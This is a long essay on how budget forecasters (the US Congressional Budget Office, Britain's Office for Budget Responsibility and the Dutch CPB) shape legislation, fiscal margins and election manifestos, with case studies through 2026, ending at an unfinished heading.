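Clinton's health plan of 1994 is the hardest case to judge. The administration said the plan would reduce the deficit over ten years, but the CBO estimated that the deficit would grow. The CBO also counted the transactions of the plan's "health alliances", through which people would have bought insurance, as part of the federal budget. Opponents used this to portray the plan as a huge expansion of government. The same kind of accounting judgement led senators to drop the 90% floor on insurers' medical spending in 2009.

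Joyce says the deficit estimate contributed to the plan's demise, which is plausible, but he made that judgment afterward. The plan also faced well-funded opposition from insurers and small businesses, and neither chamber voted on it. The record does show that the CBO contradicted one of the administration's main claims and gave its opponents an argument they used.

The evidence is much better for the Affordable Care Act, the health reform of 2010. Barack Obama had pledged not to sign a bill that added to the deficit, and a former Senate staffer told Joyce that this had "handed CBO the keys". *The “CBO Canon” and the Debate Over Tax Credits* (Gluck, 2012) quotes a New York Times report from March 2010, the month the bill became law. The newspaper reported that Democrats had worked with the CBO for more than a year and adjusted the bill whenever the CBO found that part of it threatened their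 cost targets. In *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, Joyce (2021) likewise told a House committee that knowledge of how the CBO would score provisions had shaped them.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates changed what the Affordable Care Act contained, and reporters documented this as it happened. The final estimate was that the Act would reduce deficits over ten years and beyond. It is less clear whether the bill would have failed with a worse estimate, since Obama could have broken his pledge not to sign a bill that added to the deficit. He had chosen to make that pledge, and without it the same estimates would have had less influence.

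Gluck argued that when a statute is ambiguous, courts should prefer the reading that fits the assumptions behind its cost estimate. Opponents of the Act were then claiming that it allowed subsidies only on state-run insurance exchanges, not on federal ones. The CBO had assumed subsidies on both while Congress debated the bill. The Supreme Court upheld the federal subsidies in 2015, but it relied on the Act's wording and structure rather than the CBO's estimate.

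In 2017 Republicans tried to repeal much of the Act. The House passed its bill in early May, and the CBO published its estimate of that version on 24 May, as Waxman reported at the time. The estimate came too late to influence the House vote, although members had seen estimates of earlier versions in March.

The CBO expected the bill to reduce the deficit by $119 billion over ten years, but its projection that 23 million more people would be uninsured in 2026 was damaging. Joyce calls such coverage estimates a notable and influential exception to the CBO's usual focus on budgetary effects. The CBO had a coverage figure because it has to estimate how many people will have insurance before it can estimate what insurance subsidies will cost.

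The Senate rejected the last repeal bill in July by 51 votes to 49. Coverage estimates probably made the bill harder to support, but John McCain, whose vote helped defeat it, criticised the rushed process and the lack of a proper replacement. If the estimates changed any votes, they seem to have done so by persuasion. Senators who disliked the prospect of millions losing insurance were judging the policy itself, not trying to make it fit a budget limit.

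In 2021, five House Democrats delayed the vote on Build Back Better, Joe Biden's social spending bill, by about two weeks. As Rocco recounts in The Conversation, they refused to vote until the CBO had published a full estimate, although no House rule required one. On 18 November the CBO estimated that the bill would add $367 billion to deficits over ten years, not counting revenue from stricter tax enforcement. The House passed the bill the next day. All five voted for it, and the delay didn't change the result.

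The bill then died in the Senate. Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, came out against it in December, citing inflation, the national debt and a higher CBO cost estimate. Republicans had requested that estimate, which assumed that Congress would make the bill's temporary programmes permanent. Public statements do not show whether the estimate convinced Manchin or supported a decision he had already made.

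Politicians can be selective about CBO cost estimates. Sick Note's *Phil Rocco on the Democrats' trick handcuffs* describes a letter in which Representative Kathleen Rice called a plan for Medicare to negotiate drug prices fiscally irresponsible, even though the CBO had projected it would save hundreds of billions of dollars. Rice was also one of the five Democrats who would not vote on Build Back Better without a CBO estimate.

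### Large deficits pass anyway

Congress has borrowed more than it would have if the CBO controlled fiscal policy. Most reconciliation bills since 2001 have raised deficits, according to Joyce. They include the tax cuts of 2001, 2003 and 2017, and the pandemic relief law of 2021. The 2001 tax cut is a weaker example because the CBO was then projecting ten-year surpluses of about $5.6 trillion, and supporters could say they were only returning part of the surplus to taxpayers.

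Republicans passed the 2017 tax cut even though the CBO's figures showed a significant increase in deficits. An analysis by Congress's tax staff that allowed for faster economic growth projected deficits that weren't much smaller, but Republicans replied that it still understated growth. Joyce concludes that the CBO has had limited influence over the overall budget in the past 15 years.

Estimates still affected the details of that law. Republicans overrode the usual objection to borrowing, but they adjusted the bill to fit the amount of borrowing they had allowed themselves. The budget resolution for fiscal year 2018, which Congress adopted in October 2017, allowed the bill to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the official estimate for the final version was just under that. Many of the bill's tax cuts also had expiry dates so that it would not break the Byrd rule by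 raising deficits in later years.

Cost estimates also shaped part of a Democratic bill in 2020. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, refused to tie pandemic benefits to the length of the crisis because, under scoring rules, doing so would have pushed the bill above the $3 trillion ceiling she had proposed.

Overrides are therefore common on a united majority's main priorities, and they seem to do the majority little harm. The CBO has more control over a bill when its sponsors have committed to a figure or need the votes of colleagues who care about one. It affects how legislators meet a limit much more than whether they set one.

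### Why Congress kept the office

Congress has kept the CBO even though the office makes Congress's work harder. Rocco (2021) argues in *Keeping Score* that the CBO's competence and neutrality are not enough to explain this, because Congress has cut back other expert bodies with similar reputations. In 1995, for example, it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science.

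One of the three parts of Rocco's account, which Joyce summarises, is that persistent deficits kept the CBO's work relevant. In support, Sarin reports Rocco's finding that the New York Times mentioned the office in more articles in years when the deficit was larger. This is a correlation, and it measures attention rather than power, but it is consistent with how deficit laws and promises had increased the demand for estimates.

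The CBO also had powerful defenders. The two budget committees were new in 1974 and needed information that would strengthen them against older committees and the White House. They protected the office from the Reagan administration, and later from cuts led by Speaker Newt Gingrich. An estimate that hurt one committee's bill could still help the budget committees and whichever party wanted to attack the president's plans.

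Critics found it more useful to influence the estimates than to abolish the Congressional Budget Office. Republicans pressed for "dynamic scoring", which counts a policy's effects on the wider economy and can make tax cuts look cheaper. Committees and party leaders also learned to request estimates that would help their case, as Republicans did with the second estimate for Build Back Better.

Rocco's explanation fits the record better than reputation alone, though reputation must still matter, because nobody would bother to get a favourable estimate from an office that no one believed. It probably also helps the CBO that a determined majority can get around it. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline they chose themselves and left the office in place.

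## How a forecast became a pass-or-fail test for British budgets

A determined majority in Congress can pass a bill despite a bad score. British chancellors have found it harder to ignore their forecaster, because the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the government's forecast and judges whether the government is keeping its fiscal rules.

David Miles, one of the three people who run the OBR, told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that the law requires the office to judge whether the government is more likely than not to meet its targets. A forecast surplus of £1 in the target year therefore counts as a pass and a £1 deficit as a fail. Miles thought people read far too much into which side of zero the forecast fell. He said that if headroom fell from plus £5bn to minus £5bn, the chance of meeting the rule might fall from 51% to 49%.

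### What a margin is worth

When Rachel Reeves left £9.9bn of headroom in March 2025, the OBR put her chance of meeting the rule at 54%. After her November 2025 Budget, she had £21.7bn of headroom and a 59% chance, according to FXStreet's *UK’s OBR budget delivers third largest medium term tax increase since 2010* (2025). Her headroom more than doubled, but the risk of a breach fell only from 46% to 41%. *Like watching Match of the Day when you already know the scores*, a commentary from the investment firm AJ Bell, reports that the OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at 52% with £4.2bn of headroom.

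The OBR bases these odds on the size of past forecasting errors. If the possible results form a bell curve around the central forecast, all three figures fit a standard deviation of about £95bn, so about one result in three would miss the forecast by more than that. Receipts and spending are both so large that errors of 3% in each could add £90bn to the deficit.

| Headroom in 2029-30 | Chance of meeting the rule | Chance of breaching it | Where the odds come from |
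|---|---|---|---|
| −£4.1bn (March 2025, before new measures) | 48% | 52% | Bell curve |
| £4.2bn (November 2025, before new measures) | 52% | 48% | OBR |
| £9.9bn (March 2025, after measures) | 54% | 46% | OBR |
| £21.7bn (November 2025, after measures) | 59% | 41% | OBR |
| £64bn (hypothetical) | 75% | 25% | Bell curve |

On these figures, the £14bn of savings that Reeves announced in March 2025 raised her chance of meeting the rule from about 48% to 54%. A 75% chance would have required £64bn of headroom, £42bn more than she had after the November Budget, even though that Budget raised taxes by £26bn. No chancellor is likely to go that far, so the government's odds of meeting the rule will remain fairly close to even.

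A wider margin protects much better against changes in the next forecast than against changes over four years, because the outlook usually moves less in six months, though it can still move enough to matter. Soon after the October 2024 Budget, Tom Josephs of the OBR said that a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the government's effective interest rate, the average it pays on its debt, would use up its £10bn margin, according to City AM's *Government ‘would breach fiscal rules with minor rate rise’*.

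The OBR forecasts debt interest using the average yield on government bonds, known as gilts, over a ten-day window. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation think tank, told the Treasury Committee on 17 March 2026 that this window had proved too volatile. Yields had already moved enough to cancel all the good news in that month's forecast. She suggested a three-month average as a possible alternative.

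Margins also tend to stay thin because governments spend the gains when forecasts improve. Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies told a House of Lords committee that governments operate with minimal headroom and treat changes in the forecast as "money to spend", according to Care England's *The UK’s fiscal framework* (2025).

Suppose a chancellor has headroom of £10bn and the forecast improves by £8bn. She spends the £8bn on a tax cut, which leaves her headroom at £10bn. Six months later the forecast worsens by £8bn, and she has to choose between accepting headroom of £2bn and cutting spending. If she had saved the first £8bn, the two revisions would have cancelled out and she could have left policy alone.

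### The office and the crisis of 2022

Before 2010 the Treasury made the official forecasts for its own budgets. Miles told MPs that people had come to see its budget book as a public relations exercise or, if they were being very judgmental, as "a bit more like Soviet propaganda". George Osborne set up the OBR after becoming chancellor in 2010. Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, told the Treasury Committee in June 2026 that the OBR's central task is still to remove the risk of optimism from the forecasts.

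The OBR has tended to be too optimistic. It first expected productivity growth to return to about 2.2% a year, and has since cut that assumption in stages to 1%. On average, chancellors have therefore had less room in their budgets than its forecasts implied. This counts against the view that the office's pessimism has held governments back.

In September 2022 a new prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, tried to do without a forecast. The Treasury Committee had already asked for assurance that the government was not "flying blind" into an emergency budget (Martinez, *Treasury Committee seeks assurance government is not 'flying blind' into emergency budget*). The OBR offered to prepare a forecast, but on 23 September Kwarteng announced about £45bn of tax cuts without one.

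The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days, and gilt yields rose so fast that the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the missing forecast. The government was planning heavy borrowing while interest rates were rising, and a published forecast might only have confirmed investors' fears. Pension funds that had to sell gilts quickly also drove prices down further.

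Politicians nevertheless came away with a strong sense of the consequences of bypassing the OBR. Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the office, told MPs that in its early years, when borrowing was cheap, a chancellor could have disagreed with it openly and carried on. He thinks the system was probably meant to work that way but never did, and he does not think a chancellor could do it now.

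Parliament then made it harder for a government to announce very large budget changes without published OBR figures. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for an assessment before the government announces measures worth at least 1% of GDP, or about £30bn. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. The Act does not oblige a chancellor to follow the assessment, so formal authority over taxes and spending is unchanged.

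### Benefit cuts, a leak and a new chair

Reeves made a second round of benefit cuts in March 2025 as a direct result of the thin buffer she had left the previous autumn. The following week, Richard Hughes, then chair of the OBR, told MPs that a £9.9bn buffer left policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in the OBR's figures, according to City AM's *OBR chair*.

Labour MPs rebelled against some of the cuts that summer, and ministers dropped their plan to tighten eligibility for disability benefits, which they had adopted partly to satisfy the forecast. Reeves then had to pay for the change. Such welfare reversals and the end of the two-child limit on benefits accounted for £9bn of the £11bn in spending increases in the November Budget.

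She had a little room to do so. The OBR had just cut its assumption for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1%, and many people expected a large deficit. The forecast before new measures instead showed a surplus of £4.2bn, already enough to pass. Reeves raised taxes anyway, to pay for the extra spending and to widen the margin to £21.7bn. The OBR's figures did not force her to widen it, though the experience of March presumably made a larger margin more attractive.

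On 26 November the OBR's report appeared online before Reeves had delivered the Budget, so people outside government saw its contents before MPs did. *Early OBR reports downgrades UK growth outlook as fiscal headroom doubles* (Brusnahan, 2025) called this an "unprecedented leak". The OBR took responsibility and reviewed what had happened. James Murray, a Treasury minister, told the Commons that the review had found "systemic issues" (Hansard, 2025). Hughes resigned on 1 December.

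The two remaining members ran the office for the next several months and produced the March 2026 forecast. Josephs told the Treasury Committee that the Treasury published the forecast on its own website, on the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, only minutes after receiving the web version. In July, the committee approved the economist Jonathan Haskel as the new chair, after the Treasury had taken more than six months to nominate anyone. Haskel now chairs the OBR and spoke for it after the October 2026 Budget (Alencar, 2026, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*).

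### The October 2026 Budget

By then Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey. On 20 July the Office for Budget Responsibility gave Healey an assessment of the economy and the public finances to help him start preparing his Budget, so he had an idea of his headroom before he settled his policies.

In March the margin for 2029-30 was £23.6bn, according to Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026). War in the Middle East then raised energy prices and borrowing costs, and by the Budget on 28 October the margin had fallen to £15bn. Healey did not try to restore the lost £8.6bn. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government rejects broad-based tax rises and says it used some of the margin to absorb higher debt interest. It adds, "This is what a buffer is for", and promises to rebuild the margin as soon as conditions allow.

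An £8.6bn loss in early 2025 would have cut Reeves's headroom from £9.9bn to £1.3bn, and she would probably have looked for savings. So the buffer kept a forecast revision from leading to immediate cuts, even though it had only slightly improved the odds of meeting the rule. If the old bell curve still applied, £15bn of headroom would mean about a 56% chance of meeting the rule. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because the target year is now closer. Hall-Strutt (2026) notes in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* that the OBR still regards the margin as small relative to the risks.

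Freedman (2026) argues in *The icebergs ahead* that Healey got a quiet Budget by putting off decisions until next year, when the government has to set its spending plans for the rest of the parliament. Because he left taxes alone, he will face those decisions with less protection against another bad forecast.

### Influence or power

Politicians from both main parties have complained that the OBR is too powerful. Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former minister, has called it an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". John Glen, a Conservative former Treasury minister, told witnesses before the Treasury Committee that since 2022 the OBR has been "essentially a sovereign arbiter of short-term outcomes".

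Some economists share the worry. Lydia Prieg of the left-leaning New Economics Foundation told MPs that the OBR makes value judgements when it chooses its assumptions, because the research supports a range of figures. She also said that a technocratic body should not be able to veto a chancellor's decisions. She would return the forecast to the Treasury and have it criticised by a larger committee whose members could disagree with one another. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, would also return the forecast to the Treasury and have an independent body point out clear errors, although he thinks the OBR's forecasting record is good.

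People who have run similar offices reject the charge. Elmendorf recalled a senator telling a director of the Congressional Budget Office, "You are not God", and agreed with the senator. Laura van Geest, who ran the Dutch forecaster, said the British press tends to report that the OBR has left a chancellor with no room to move. She disagrees because the government designs the framework, and she thinks a government that dislikes the facts may want someone else to blame.

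Curtice made a similar point with a football analogy, saying that a chancellor who disagrees with the referee "can take the penalty anyway". Glen replied that in reality this does not happen, because a chancellor who can't get past the OBR and meet the rules knows how damaging it would be to go ahead.

Bell, speaking for the government, accepted part of this. He told the Treasury Committee that governments are free to reject the OBR's forecast as the basis for their decisions, but that every one has accepted it. He argued that the real constraint is the debt itself, since debt interest has risen by about 2% of GDP. Curtice agrees that the public finances are the underlying problem, and thinks the rules have been too loose.

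This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that abolishing the OBR would free up money, but it explains March 2025 less well. The forecast had worsened by £14bn, about a seventh of the standard deviation, and a change that small is poor evidence on whether Britain can afford its debts. Curtice points out that gilt investors have reacted to quite small changes in policy, so Reeves may have been right to worry about them. But the £9.9bn figure and the March date came from her rule, her previous margin and the OBR's estimates, not from investors.

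The way officials treat the OBR also suggests that it has unusual influence. The MP Yuan Yang told the committee that, according to Hunt's former chief of staff, Hunt's team once brought the Chief Medical Officer to a meeting with the OBR to discuss musculoskeletal disorders. Miles did not regard most such contact as lobbying, but he saw a danger that clever people in the Treasury would work on changing the OBR's mind instead of telling the chancellor what they think is best. He thought the Treasury might have moved "a little way down that road". Clift said that some plans never leave the Treasury because officials expect the OBR to react badly to them.

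The OBR has considerable de facto authority by the measures used for other advisers. Ministers change their plans in response to its figures, no government has rejected its forecast, and the one government that went without a forecast collapsed within weeks. This is compatible with what Elmendorf and van Geest say about who makes the decisions, because de facto authority does not require formal power.

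"Veto" is a misleading word for this control, though, because someone with a veto chooses what to block. The OBR isn't allowed to comment on whether a policy is a good idea, and its estimate can lead a minister to drop a policy that everyone at the OBR would have liked.

Chancellors can also pass the test by promising tight spending in later years, because the OBR generally has to take the government's stated plans at face value. Or they can change the rule. Clift says fiscal rules rarely last more than two years, and Hughes told MPs that his "heart sinks" whenever a new set comes up for discussion, as City AM's *Made to be broken?* reported. Governments have overridden their own rules many times without interfering with the forecast. The OBR's control is strongest when a chancellor has staked her reputation on keeping the current rules, as Reeves had.

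Miles said it would be "excellent" if chancellors more often respected the OBR's forecast, explained why they thought it too pessimistic and went ahead anyway. Elmendorf also thinks such disagreement can be healthy, but warned that governments need evidence to support it. In 2025 the Trump administration predicted that its tax and spending bill would greatly increase growth. The Congressional Budget Office and at least three outside groups expected far less, and Elmendorf thinks the administration persuaded few people.

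### Whether a wider margin would help

The Treasury Committee published its report on the OBR on 23 September 2026, after four hearings and 27 written submissions. It concluded that policymakers should stop blaming the OBR for hard choices, and that calls for reform often come from a wish to spend more. It rejected any fundamental change to the office's position or independence. It recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules, and a parliamentary debate on the OBR's long-term projections.

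Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said it was "simply not true" that the OBR has a stranglehold on ministers, and blamed chancellors' thin margins instead. According to WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, the Lords Economic Affairs Committee had argued in April that a small buffer makes a breach of the rules more likely, which leads to speculation about new measures and a preoccupation with the headroom figure.

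Dan Davies (2026) replied in *headroom on the headroom* on the day the MPs' report came out. Davies argues that a good forecast already includes everything the forecaster could predict, so only surprises can change it, and surprises are random. A government that ties its budget to the gap between a forecast and a target is therefore basing decisions on a forecast residual, the part nobody could predict, and every six months it discovers either a "war chest" or a "black hole".

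Davies does not think a bigger margin would solve this. If everyone has to drive 10% below the speed limit, that becomes the new speed limit. Similarly, a chancellor who has to keep a buffer will soon need a second buffer to protect the first. The margin would also have to be very large, because forecast errors are large and tend to cluster around crises, when a sudden new constraint does the most harm. Davies also doubts that the OBR was ever meant to be neutral, since Osborne was fairly open about wanting to make his policies harder for later governments to reverse.

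The bell curve supports Davies on the size of the errors, but some of his other claims fit recent events less well. He says that investment absorbs most of the swings, but the rule that now binds covers day-to-day spending, and in March 2025 much of the adjustment fell on benefits. The revisions have not been purely random either, since the OBR has repeatedly cut its productivity assumption. That gives chancellors a separate reason to keep some money back. Davies also calls it a demonstrable fact that fiscal outcomes have been worse since 2010, but a pandemic and two energy shocks make it hard to blame the OBR for that.

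Hillier and Davies agree on more than their tone suggests. Thin margins can be the chancellor's fault even if the rule is a poor way to steer a budget, and neither claim requires the OBR to have overstepped its role. They disagree mainly about whether the margin can remain a buffer without becoming a target. Reeves's behaviour supports Davies, because she restored her margin to exactly £9.9bn in March 2025 and then raised taxes in November when she was already meeting the rule. Healey's decision a month after Davies wrote supports Hillier, because he let the margin shrink and left broad-based taxes alone, though he has promised to rebuild it. If he raises taxes to do that while still comfortably meeting the rule, the buffer will have become the kind of target Davies described.

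## How the limits of a model shape what politicians propose

Deficit laws and fiscal rules gave American and British estimates much of their influence. But a forecaster can influence policy without such rules by publishing results that politicians want to do well in.

Suppose two parties each have €1bn to spend. One cuts income tax, and the forecaster expects people to work more and pay back €200m in tax within four years. The other hires teachers, whose pupils will earn more and pay back €1.5bn, but not for twenty years. If the forecaster looks only four years ahead, the tax cut costs €800m and the teachers cost €1bn. The second party can accept the worse result or move its money to a policy that scores better. The forecaster creates this pressure even though it applies the same method to both parties and may not prefer either policy.

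### Costing election manifestos

The CPB has costed Dutch election manifestos since 1986. No law requires parties to take part, and the results are not binding. The CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023) describes the exercise as a way to turn parties' intentions into specific measures that people can compare, and to show the trade-offs between aims such as purchasing power, jobs and the deficit.

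The CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the twelfth edition, describes the procedure. A party submits its measures, and CPB staff help make them specific enough to cost. The CPB estimates their direct effect on the budget, and the party may make limited changes. The CPB then models the whole package, including its effects on the wider economy, and the party may adjust it again. These exchanges are confidential, so voters see only the final version, much as the public sees a bill only after its drafters have reacted to an informal estimate. The CPB considers this private revision one of the main benefits, because parties discover unintended effects.

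The whole process takes months. Even in 2023, when an early election forced the CPB to hurry, 14 weeks passed between its *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), which set the ground rules, and the published results.

The CPB's ground rules affect which measures are worth submitting. It ignores most measures below €200m and anything the national government cannot do itself. In 2025 it also left out some complex measures that it had never costed before, or offered the party a simpler version. It limits how much a party can save through unspecified cuts to the civil service and subsidies, since such cuts hide who would lose.

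The CPB also assumes that a government could carry out every reform within four years, which it admits is unrealistic. This helps parties with sweeping plans. Volt, a pro-European party, and JA21, a right-wing one, both proposed replacing nearly all income-related allowances and tax credits with a single household allowance. The agencies involved would need many years to adapt their systems.

### Who takes part

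Eight parties took part in 2023, and ten of the 27 parties contesting the 2025 election did. The Socialist Party and two radical-right parties, Forum for Democracy and Geert Wilders's PVV, declined in 2025, according to Jaspers's *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (2025). Jaspers, a critic of the exercise, calls the 300-page result a maze that no ordinary person can get through.

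Van Geest, the former head of the CPB, said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the Dutch compare the costing exercise to playing football against Germany, because a party can lose but hardly ever wins. A party that campaigns mainly on something the CPB doesn't measure has even less to gain from taking part. The PVV, best known for opposing immigration, came first in the 2023 election without a costed manifesto.

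A party that refuses to have its manifesto costed can still lose some attention. When the accountancy firm PwC surveyed the tax plans that might feature in coalition talks, it covered only likely coalition parties with costed manifestos. Baarsma, Jakma and van der Maas (2025) explain in *Coalitieradar belastingen* that this kept the survey to realistic and well-founded proposals.

### Do parties design for the model?

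Dutch workers generally pay income tax on their pensions but not on their pension contributions. Restricting this tax break raises more tax now and less in later decades. The CPB's shortened 2023 edition, *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028*, had no long-term indicators, so the later loss did not appear in the main results. Six of the eight parties proposed some restriction on pension saving. Volt wanted to abolish the tax break for new saving, which was the main reason its projected deficit was 2.2% of GDP rather than the 3.6% projected under existing policy.

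In 2025 the CPB again published debt projections for 2060, so the later loss was no longer hidden. Seven of the ten parties, including Volt, still wanted to lower the income limit for the tax break. This suggests that parties did not choose these measures only because the loss was hidden. Some presumably wanted to reduce a benefit for high earners, whatever the CPB measured.

The evidence on poverty is similarly mixed. In 2023 the CPB added a poverty indicator, and all eight parties' plans reduced child poverty (CPB 2023). But economic security was also a major campaign theme, so the parties might have done this anyway. The indicator did give politicians a new way to attack their rivals. In 2025 the CPB projected that 3.5% of people would be in poverty in 2030 under the plans of the VVD, a centre-right party, compared with 2.6% under existing policy. Jaspers describes Frans Timmermans, who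 led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, angrily telling a television audience that the VVD would push more than 150,000 people into poverty.

The clearest allegation of gaming concerns a five-point scale, from two arrows down to two arrows up, that the CPB used in 2025 to summarise nine results. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that parties worked out where the cut-offs were, and that such a scale "will be manipulated".

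Parties had an incentive to adjust their plans just enough to get a better symbol. A party got a neutral symbol if its plans changed the budget balance by less than 0.3% of GDP in either direction. A party worsening the balance by 0.4% could therefore remove its downward arrow by saving 0.2%, while a party worsening it by 0.2% could save 0.4% and still have the same neutral symbol.

Van Geest was no longer running the CPB by then, and some of her details are wrong. She recalled cut-offs of 0.1 or 0.2 and said that arrows had replaced decimals, but the CPB still published figures for most of the economic results. The figures only partly support her account. Volt, the Christian party ChristenUnie and the centrist NSC reduced long-run working hours by 2.9%, 2.7% and 2.8%, just short of the 3% cut-off for two downward arrows. But the liberal D66 and the Christian democratic CDA worsened the budget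 balance by about 0.3% of GDP, just enough for a downward arrow. A party trying to avoid that arrow would have saved a little more. With ten parties and several scales, some results will also fall near a cut-off by chance.

People can also read too much into the symbols. After the CPB and PBL's *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) assessed the new government's plans, the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, recorded a question about whether the absence of a second upward arrow for housing meant the government was doing too little to build 100,000 homes a year. But the arrows show housing supply relative to what the CPB expects under existing policy, not relative to the government's target.

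Parties can also submit measures that differ from what they tell voters, because the CPB costs the submission and not the published manifesto. A party can promise a power station in its manifesto, for example, and still claim savings from cutting nuclear funds in its costing. Laka, a group that follows nuclear energy, found in its *Inventarisatie van standpunten over kernenergie in de programma’s van politieke partijen* (2025) that the CDA, D66, Volt and ChristenUnie supported nuclear power in their manifestos but took billions away from it in the costed versions. The CDA's position was less contradictory than this suggests, because the CPB also lists extra money from the party for small reactors.

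The CPB also affects proposals earlier, through its booklets of policy options. Van Geest said the CPB makes sure every type of party can find something it likes in them. The CPB planned a new series, due in 2026, that would estimate the effects of policy options using the same indicators as the manifesto costings. A party could then choose measures whose estimated effects it already knew. Even a list balanced between left and right favours measures that economists know how to quantify.

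### Education as a cost

Scientists had complained since 2013 that the costings discouraged spending on education and research. Erasmus Magazine's *New CPB analysis a step forward for education and research* recounts their argument that the results included the cost of a teacher or laboratory but left out most of the benefit, which came too late or was too hard to calculate. Hans Clevers, then president of the Dutch academy of sciences, complained that in the costings, four years of schooling added no economic value to an eight-year-old. Even Mark Rutte, then prime minister, agreed.

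An academy committee chaired by Mirjam van Praag, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed changes in 2023, and the CPB adopted most of them. It now uses arrows, without figures, to show effects on how well educated people are, which it calls "human capital". In 2025 GroenLinks-PvdA, D66 and Volt got two upward arrows and JA21 got one. The VVD got a downward arrow, mainly for cuts to higher education.

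Van Praag thinks the old method led parties to invest too little. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much they would otherwise have spent. The CDA planned to cut education spending in 2023 and to raise it slightly in 2025, though one party's change of mind could have many causes.

The new indicator still has gaps. The CPB counts limits on foreign students as a loss of future workers, but not as a loss of human capital. It also doesn't measure what education contributes to democracy. And because the indicator gives an arrow without a figure, a party can't use it to judge whether better schools are worth a larger deficit.

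### Easier coalition talks?

Van Geest also told the Treasury Committee that parties with costed manifestos find it far easier to compromise when they form a government. Most parties in the 2026 Dutch government had their manifestos costed, compared with only one in the previous government, and the negotiations to form the 2026 government went more easily.

This makes sense, because negotiators can trade specific measures that the CPB has costed on the same assumptions. But two governments are not much evidence, and the earlier talks had to include the PVV, which other parties had long kept out of government. The 2021 negotiations are contrary evidence, since all four parties in that coalition had costed manifestos and the country still waited a record 299 days for a government.

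### Four American proposals

Sarin argues that the official US method works against "progressive" policies, by which she means public investment in future generations and efforts to reduce inequality. She blames the rules Congress sets, not the people who apply them. She supports these policies, worked on tax enforcement in Joe Biden's Treasury, and helps lead the Budget Lab at Yale, which produced some of her alternative estimates.

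Her four cases involve the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), the congressional committee whose staff estimate the effects of tax bills.

| Proposal | Official ten-year estimate | Convention behind it | Sarin's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top tax rate on capital gains to 25% | Raises $123bn | One assumption about how many sales people postpone | From a loss of $1bn to a gain of $558bn |
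| Make the larger child tax credit of 2021 permanent | Costs $1.25tn, or $113bn more with effects on growth | Includes reduced work but not the benefits of less child poverty | No rival total; cites research putting the cost of child poverty at nearly 4% of GDP a year |
| Spend $80bn on the tax agency | Raises about $200bn | Ten-year limit and little allowance for deterrence | Raises $560bn to nearly $1tn |
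| Admit more skilled migrants under a 2022 bill | Costs $3.4bn | Leaves out effects on productivity | A lower cost, with no figure |

The capital gains dispute is about how people respond to a higher tax rate. They owe the tax only when they sell an asset, and if they hold it until they die, nobody pays tax on the gain up to that point. A higher rate gives them more reason to wait. The JCT assumes an elasticity of about −0.7, so on a crude calculation, doubling the rate from 20% to 40% would reduce taxable gains by 70%, from $1.25tn to $375bn a year, and revenue would fall from $250bn to $150bn.

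Sarin thinks this response is too large, because more than half of capital gains now reach taxpayers through business distributions that they cannot time, and many postponed sales happen within a few years. With an elasticity of −0.5, the 25% rate would raise $232bn, nearly twice the official estimate. But the top of her range assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, which is hard to believe, and one study she cites finds a long-run elasticity of −0.79. This case shows how much can depend on one uncertain assumption, but not that the official assumption is biased.

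The child tax credit is a better example of an omission. In 2021 Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also gave the full amount to the lowest-earning families, who had previously received only part of it because they owed too little tax. Child poverty fell by 46% that year, to a record low of about 5%, and more than doubled after the increase expired.

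In its analysis of a permanent increase, the JCT accounted for parents working less because they had more money, but stated that it ignored any long-run benefits from lower child poverty. Sarin's figure of nearly 4% of GDP doesn't fill this gap, because the estimate could not separate the effect of low income from the other effects of growing up poor. Studies of the 2021 credit found no significant fall in employment, but parents might respond differently to a permanent one. The benefit is therefore uncertain, though unlikely to be zero.

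The estimates for tax enforcement differ mainly because of deterrence, the extra tax people pay when they think an audit is more likely. Sarin's article includes a second calculation with even higher totals, in which the $80bn would have raised about $1.1tn by the tenth year if deterrence brought in as much as direct enforcement, and $1.7tn if it brought in three times as much.

Timing also matters, since new auditors can take five years to become fully productive. But Sarin exaggerates the difference when she claims that the gain over twenty years is more than 25 times the CBO's estimate. She puts the CBO's figure for the second decade at zero, while her own figures assume that the IRS will have the money to maintain its new staff and systems. Two budget guidelines create a more basic problem, because they prevent such revenue from counting as deficit reduction, so money for enforcement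 officially appears only as spending.

For skilled migration, the CBO already departs from its usual method by counting the taxes that new arrivals would pay. In 2014 it estimated on this basis that an earlier visa bill would reduce deficits by $110bn, so the convention does not always make immigration look expensive. But the CBO leaves out migrants' effects on other people's productivity. One study found that when immigrant graduates' share of a state's population rises by one percentage point, patents per person rise by up to nearly 20%. But another found that winning an extra visa does little for a firm's innovation and displaces other workers. Sarin thinks the cost estimate probably contributed to Congress dropping an exemption for scientists with doctorates from the 2022 bill.

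### The complaint about tax cuts

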